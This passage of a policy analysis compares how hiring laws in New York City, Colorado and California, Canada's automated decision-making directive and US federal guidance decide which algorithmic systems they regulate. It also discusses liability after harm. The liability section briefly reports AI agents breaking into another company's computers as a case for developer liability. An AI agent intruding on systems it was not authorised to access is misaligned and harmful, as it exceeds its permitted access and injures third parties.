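Suppose a large retailer uses the same hiring tool in all three places. The tool scores 200 applicants for a job, and the recruiter reads only the 40 highest-scoring files before choosing whom to interview. The other 160 applicants are rejected without anyone opening their files. In a variation, the recruiter also opens each of those 160 files for ten seconds. The table gives the probable results, using Colorado's interim standard.

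| | 160 applicants nobody reads | 40 applicants the recruiter reads properly | 160 applicants read for ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Covered, because the employer relied solely on the score | Not covered if another criterion weighs at least as much | Employer can argue that other factors weighed as much |
| Colorado | Covered, with little evidence to rebut the presumption | Presumed covered if the result matches the score, but the employer can rebut this | Depends on whether ten seconds is a review of "substantial information" |
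| California | Covered, because no human took part | Not covered | Depends on whether ten seconds is enough to "review and analyze" a file |

All three laws cover the people the tool hurts most. But an autonomy trigger would cover them too if a court looked at each applicant separately rather than at the whole hiring process. The software alone made the decision for those 160 people, even though the retailer would call it a decision-support system.

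An influence trigger adds protection mainly for the 40 applicants whose files the recruiter reads, and the laws differ in how they treat those applicants. Fisher Phillips, a law firm for employers, advises that Colorado's presumption would apply whenever a recruiter looks at a ranked list and hires from the top of it. California's definition does not cover the same recruiter's decision.

The variation takes the recruiter about 27 minutes and gives the retailer an argument under each of the laws. SIFMA's proposal might give the retailer another argument in Colorado, that the tool only sorted applications for a human to read.

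A covered employer's duties also differ by place. It must publish a bias audit in New York and explain a rejection in Colorado. In California it must generally let people opt out or appeal to a human, but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes an exception for tools that only assess ability to do the job, work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. The retailer might well qualify for that exception.

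### Measuring influence in practice

None of these laws requires anyone to measure how much a system's output changes decisions, though such measurements would make arguments about ten-second reviews matter less. Colorado's law comes closest, because it lets the attorney general define "objective indicators" of material influence.

The easiest evidence to collect is an override log, which records how often people depart from the tool's output. It is also the weakest evidence because, as with the lenders in SCHUFA, agreement does not show whether the recruiter followed the tool or reached the same view independently.

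Having the recruiter record a judgement before seeing the score and a final decision afterwards gives better evidence. Chanda and colleagues used this sequence with their physicians. The share of judgements that change directly measures influence. The method also works for a single applicant, who could see that the recruiter changed "interview" to "reject" after seeing the score. But it slows the work, and a hurried recruiter may enter a meaningless first answer. Committing to a view first may also make recruiters more resistant to the score, so the measured influence could be lower than in ordinary work.

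The strongest way to measure a system's influence is to withhold its output at random, as in the Dane County trial, and compare decisions made with and without it. The comparison has to separate high scores from low ones because their effects can cancel out. If a company tests its hiring tool on equal numbers of applicants with high and low scores, the tool could raise the hiring rate in one group and lower it equally in the other, leaving the overall rate unchanged.

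| Share whom recruiters interview | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with low scores | 30% | 10% |
| Applicants with high scores | 50% | 70% |
| All applicants | 40% | 40% |

The score changes the outcome for at least one applicant in five but leaves the overall interview rate unchanged. A regulator who looked only at that rate would conclude that the score had no influence.

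Such a trial would need roughly 375 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 35% to 45%. A firm that hires ten people a year can't produce that many, although a vendor could pool results from many customers. The pooled results could be misleading, because one customer's recruiters may follow the tool much more closely than another's.

Withholding the score is harder when the tool also decides which files the recruiter reads. The retailer could have the recruiter read 20 of the 160 rejected files, chosen at random and without scores. If the recruiter would have advanced five of them, the tool probably excluded about 40 people the recruiter would have advanced. The sample is small, so the true number could be from about 15 to 80. A regulator would still learn more from this rough estimate than from the retailer's statement of how much weight it gives the score.

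Methods that measure a tool's influence on decisions cannot classify it before anyone has used it. Colorado's lawmakers dealt with this by basing developers' duties on how developers market or configure a tool, much as the EU's AI Act relies on intended purpose. Influence can also grow after the first test as staff come to trust the software. Strong influence is not in itself a fault, since people have good reason to follow accurate advice. Influence is a sensible condition for a right to an explanation, but a poor guide to which tools are dangerous.

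### Whether influence is a better test

Influence triggers remove the simplest way to avoid an autonomy trigger, since an employer can't avoid New York's or Colorado's law just by having a manager sign the final decision. The employer can still argue about how much weight the system's output received in New York, or about the size of other factors in Colorado. "Substantially" and "materially" leave more room for argument than "solely" does.

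Drafters who try to define influence precisely tend to end up describing the human reviewer instead. California's test of human involvement and Colorado's interim standard rely on nearly the same facts: the reviewer's understanding, authority and consideration of other evidence. These are easier to check than influence, but a reviewer can have all of them and still follow the software, so the outcome can depend on how well the review is documented.

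Colorado's presumption is still an improvement, because it makes the deployer produce evidence when a decision matches the output. In New York, an employer that says nothing faces no consequences unless an inspector happens to look. The presumption would be stronger if a written account of what the recruiter read were not enough to rebut it. A first judgement recorded before the score appeared, or a trial with some scores withheld, would address the Chamber's complaint about correlation and show whether the recruiter had made any decision of their own.

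## Rules set by the size of the effect

An effect trigger depends on what a decision does to people, so nobody has to establish first how much the software shaped the decision. The most developed example is the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019 and binds federal departments as internal policy rather than statute. It covers technology that "assists or replaces the judgment" of officials when they make an *administrative decision*, one that affects somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. The effect on those subject to the decision then largely determines how strict the duties are.

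### A scope that ignores who decides

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* states that the directive applies even when "an officer makes the final decision". Its examples of covered systems include software that estimates the probability of fraud, recommends approving or denying a benefit, or summarises a client's information for an officer. A program that labels benefit claims "likely fraud" is therefore covered no matter how often officers follow the label.

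The directive also isn't limited to AI. The EU's AI Act probably leaves out the points formula because senior officers chose the points by judgement, but the Canadian directive covers it because the formula automates that judgement. Software that only applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18, falls outside the directive.

The largest gaps in the directive's coverage depend on the institution using the system rather than the system's effect. The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, but not to the Canada Revenue Agency or the armed forces. It also excludes national security systems, although the guide encourages departments to comply as far as they can. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until a department significantly modifies them.

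### From answers to a score

Before putting a system into use, a department must complete and publish an *algorithmic impact assessment*, an online questionnaire that produces a score. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The risk questions are worth up to 169 points in total.

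| Area | Maximum points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Project, such as whether it serves disadvantaged groups | 22 | 13% |
| System, such as who developed it | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm, such as whether anyone can explain its output | 15 | 9% |
| Type of decision | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 52 | 31% |
| Data, such as whether it includes personal information | 55 | 33% |

*Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (Government of Canada, 2025) gives the wording of the impact questions. Officials state whether the effects of a decision are reversible and how long they could last. On a scale from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", they rate the possible effects on rights, equality, health and economic interests, as well as the harm to someone the system wrongly includes or overlooks. One question covers whether the automation is full or partial.

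The department's risk points, as a percentage of the maximum, determine the level. Up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV. Earning at least 80% of the 77 points for protective measures reduces the department's risk score by 15%. A system with 95 risk points would be at 56%, in Level III, but the reduction would bring it to 48%, in Level II.

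This measures effect less directly than it seems to. A system with the maximum score for impact and type of decision but no other points would have 60 of 169 points, or 36%, which would put it in Level II. A real system with effects that serious would almost certainly also get points for personal data and other risks. But two systems that can do equal harm may still be placed at different levels because one uses more sensitive data or a less transparent algorithm.

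Officials who don't know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. This is perverse, because a department that has investigated a risk and found it serious can score higher than one that never investigated it.

### What the levels require

Every covered system needs testing, monitoring, legal advice and a way for clients to challenge the decision. Other duties increase with the level, and the table lists the main ones from the directive's 2023 text.

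| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one qualified expert, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal | At least two experts, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal |
| Notice before a decision | None | Plain-language notice | Plain-language notice and published documentation |
| Final decision | System may decide | System may decide | A human must decide |
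| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Treasury Board |

Level III also requires a human to make the final decision, but the department's most senior official can approve the system. At Level I, clients get only a published explanation of common results. At Level IV, anyone refused a benefit or service must receive an explanation of their own case.

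Requiring a human decision adds little protection when a system only supports decisions, because a person already makes them. Any extra protection has to come from the directive's other duties, such as expert review and training. Reviewers could ask how many wrong recommendations officers catch, and training could help officers catch more, but the directive sets no minimum. Canada therefore doesn't use a human's presence to decide which systems the rules cover, but it still relies on that presence as a safeguard for the most serious decisions.

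### An assessment that came out at Level I

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine-learning tool that helps manage the workload in Employment Insurance, the country's unemployment benefit scheme. Officials ticked the category for software that sorts and prioritises content. They explained that the new process gives priority to active claims, and that officers recalculate a claim if the client asks about their file.

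The answers produced 30 risk points and 29 points for protective measures. An earlier version of the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had maximums of 126 and 46. On that scale, the risk score was 24%, just inside Level I, and the score for protective measures was 63%, too low for the discount. On the current scale, the risk score would be 18%, also Level I.

The tool therefore needed no peer review and no notice to clients, and it could make decisions without direct human involvement. This may be reasonable for software that mostly affects the order of work. But the recalculation safeguard depends on clients asking, and they have less reason to ask if nobody has told them about the software.

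On the earlier scale, three more points would have put the tool at 26%, in Level II, where notice and peer review are required. Whether a delayed or missed payment has "little to no" or a "moderate" effect on someone's economic interests is a matter of judgement, and for a person without savings the effect may be more serious than either.

### Departments grading themselves

A department benefits from a low score, which means less work and fewer approvals. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study of several such questionnaires, notes that the Canadian one scores answers in real time. This lets officials see which features of a project make it risky and redesign them, but it also lets them see which answer would keep it at a lower level.

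Peer review partly addresses this concern, because reviewers examine the assessment itself and its supporting documents (Government of Canada, 2025). However, the *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires a review only at Levels II to IV. If a department wrongly scores a system at Level I, the low score also exempts it from the review that might have exposed the mistake. Having outsiders check a random sample of Level I assessments would help catch such mistakes at little cost.

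A department can also fail to publish an assessment. Researchers found only 18 published assessments in April 2024, five years after the directive took effect (Western News, 2024).

That number is very small compared with the 303 automated tools in a register compiled by the researcher Joanna Redden, 95% of them used by federal agencies, CJME reported. But the two figures don't give a compliance rate, because many of those tools make no administrative decisions, and others are too old to be covered or belong to exempt institutions.

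The official register has a similar limitation. It opened in November 2025 with more than 400 systems from 42 institutions, but some were only early research, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that departments used 86% of the systems internally. The entries described what the software could do but systematically obscured the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that its use required. A claimant could learn from the register that a system exists, but not how officers treat its advice.

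### Recent amendments

Canada has revised the directive several times. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the 2023 amendments extended it to internal services, such as decisions about government employees, and required departments to publish assessments and peer reviews before launch.

The next review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), addressed compliance more directly. Staff proposed that a senior official approve each assessment and sign a summary of how the system meets the requirements, and that the Secretariat publish a yearly overview. Departments would also record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which their own staff overrode the system, and use these records to correct problems. If the override records also showed what happened to the clients, they could reveal errors that nobody predicted.

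The current instructions for the assessment reflect at least part of this proposal, since departments must now approve their assessments whenever they update them. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply with the revised directive, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on adapting American risk guidance to Canada. Button's company guide, *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, specifies that the deadline applied to systems departments had developed or bought before 24 June 2025.

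### Unforeseen effects, small harms and trivial software

Officials applying an effect trigger must describe harm before it happens. The Secretariat concedes that risks are "difficult to fully anticipate" during development. It therefore wants departments to complete the assessment at the start of the design phase, repeat it before launch, and review it on a schedule and after changes. Repeating the assessment helps only if somebody looks for harm between assessments. The makers of the first Epic sepsis model could have predicted that a missed case might kill a patient, but it took an independent study to show how many cases the model missed.

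It is often easier to predict how serious a mistake would be than how often it will happen. Officials can know that losing unemployment benefits is serious without knowing how often the software will be wrong. This is a good reason to decide which systems need testing by the size of their effects, and to judge whether they are safe only after seeing the test results.

Small harms to many people are harder to accommodate. The Canadian questions cover severity (*s* in the formula introduced at the beginning) in detail, but they barely measure the number of decisions, *N*. They cover the *proportion* of clients the system will affect, so the answer can be the same for a programme with 500 clients and one with five million. Suppose one system wrongly delays $100 payments to 200,000 people by a month, and another wrongly refuses $50,000 grants to 20 people. The first holds back $20 million and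 the second denies $1 million, but the delay would probably score lower on impact because it is brief and reversible. The totals aren't enough to determine which is worse, since most people can wait for $100 but some need it to buy food. A rule could still require extra review above a certain number of affected people, whatever the harm to each.

The opposite complaint is that a broad trigger based on effects catches trivial software. Canada's guide excludes spam filters, cost calculations from published prices, and checks that a form is complete. But it includes software that only presents information from several sources to an officer, and departments must answer more than 100 questions about even a harmless program of that kind. The light duties at Level I reduce this burden but don't remove it. A short preliminary form could reduce it further, although it would also give departments another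 chance to grade themselves leniently.

### "High-impact AI" in the United States

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a narrower rule for US federal agencies. Memorandum M-25-21 defined AI as *high-impact* when its output serves as a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It gave agencies a year to introduce minimum safeguards for such systems, including testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal.

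The definition doesn't require the absence of a human, so an officer's signature alone doesn't exempt a system. But it combines the effect trigger with an influence trigger, because the system's output must also be a principal basis for the decision. Suppose an agency refuses a disability benefit after considering a software score, a medical report, an interview and the applicant's work history. Canada's directive would cover the software because it assisted the decision. Under the American definition, the agency could argue that the score was only one of four factors and so not a principal basis. If officers actually follow the score and use the other three factors to justify the result, the applicant loses safeguards because of how the agency describes its process. New York City's hiring law has the same weakness. In both cases, the organisation that would bear the duties first judges whether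 they apply.

Impact assessments and testing cost money, and an agency that had to apply them to every search tool might do them badly everywhere. The narrower "principal basis" category directs the effort to the systems that probably matter most. It would do so more reliably if agencies had to compare decisions made with and without the system's output.

### Liability after the harm

Liability requires no prediction, because a court considers harm that has already occurred. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes one proposal. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

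Such a rule most clearly covers an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026. The victim is a third party, the agent acted, and its developer did not intend the intrusion. Harm done through advice fits less well. The layoff adviser described earlier wrongly listed some employees for dismissal. Those employees are third parties to the arrangement between the developer and the employer, and the developer did not intend the mistakes. But it is doubtful that returning a list is an "action against" them, since the employer carried out the dismissals.

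Even if advice counted as an action, the developer could argue that the managers' decision caused the harm. American negligence law does not always accept this argument, because the original party may remain liable if another person's intervention was foreseeable. The argument is weaker for a developer that advertises a tool for choosing whom to dismiss than for the developer of a general chatbot, because the first should expect managers to follow the tool's advice. Legislators who wanted to cover advisory systems could state that liability extends to harm from foreseeable reliance on a model's output.

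Making the developer pay for every bad decision might be unwise, because employers would then have less reason to check the system's advice. The employer knows its staff, decides how long they have for review and benefits from the decision, so it can often prevent a mistake more cheaply than the developer can. Sharing liability according to what each party could have prevented would give both a reason to take care. It would also avoid a repeat of the Uber case, in which all the criminal liability fell on the safety driver.

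Liability is an imperfect substitute for rules set in advance. To bring a claim, dismissed employees must know that software was involved, and they need evidence that only the employer and the developer hold. Few people will sue over a late $100 payment unless they can sue as a group, even if 200,000 others have the same claim. Compensation also cannot undo some harms, such as a death or a wrongful detention. Notices and records like those Canada requires at higher levels would make liability work better, because injured people could use them to start a claim.

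### Autonomy as one factor among several

Regulators can reject autonomy as the trigger and still take it into account. Several existing rules combine it with other conditions, but they use it in very different ways.

| Rule | What brings a system under the rule | Role of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | A solely automated decision with a significant effect | Necessary condition |
| Canada's directive | Assisting or replacing judgement in an administrative decision | One question in the assessment; high levels require a human decision |
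| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Mainly the intended use | Affects the kind of human oversight required |
| Utah's acne pilot | A state agreement for a narrow service | Increases in stages, as physicians review less |

Under all of these except Article 22, a system that only advises can still be subject to serious duties. Autonomy then helps determine which safeguards make sense. For example, a system that stops benefit payments by itself needs a limit on how many it can stop in an hour and a quick way to restore the money. One that only advises an officer needs regular tests of how well officers catch its errors.

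Using autonomy to adjust the amount of regulation is riskier. If partial automation earned fewer points than full automation, a department just above the line between two levels could add a perfunctory human approval to escape peer review. This would be a smaller version of the loophole in Article 22. One remedy is to let autonomy add to the duties set by a system's effects but never reduce them. A department that wants lighter duties because people review the output would have to show that the reviewers catch the system's errors.

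This would treat some careful departments harshly at first, since they would have no such evidence for a new system. Utah's pilot suggests a way to gather it. A department could begin with full review and plant known errors among the cases, and its duties would be relaxed only when the results justified it. Departments could not run that test on decisions with no known right answer, such as whether to release a defendant, so the duties for those decisions would have to stay at the level set by the size of the effects.
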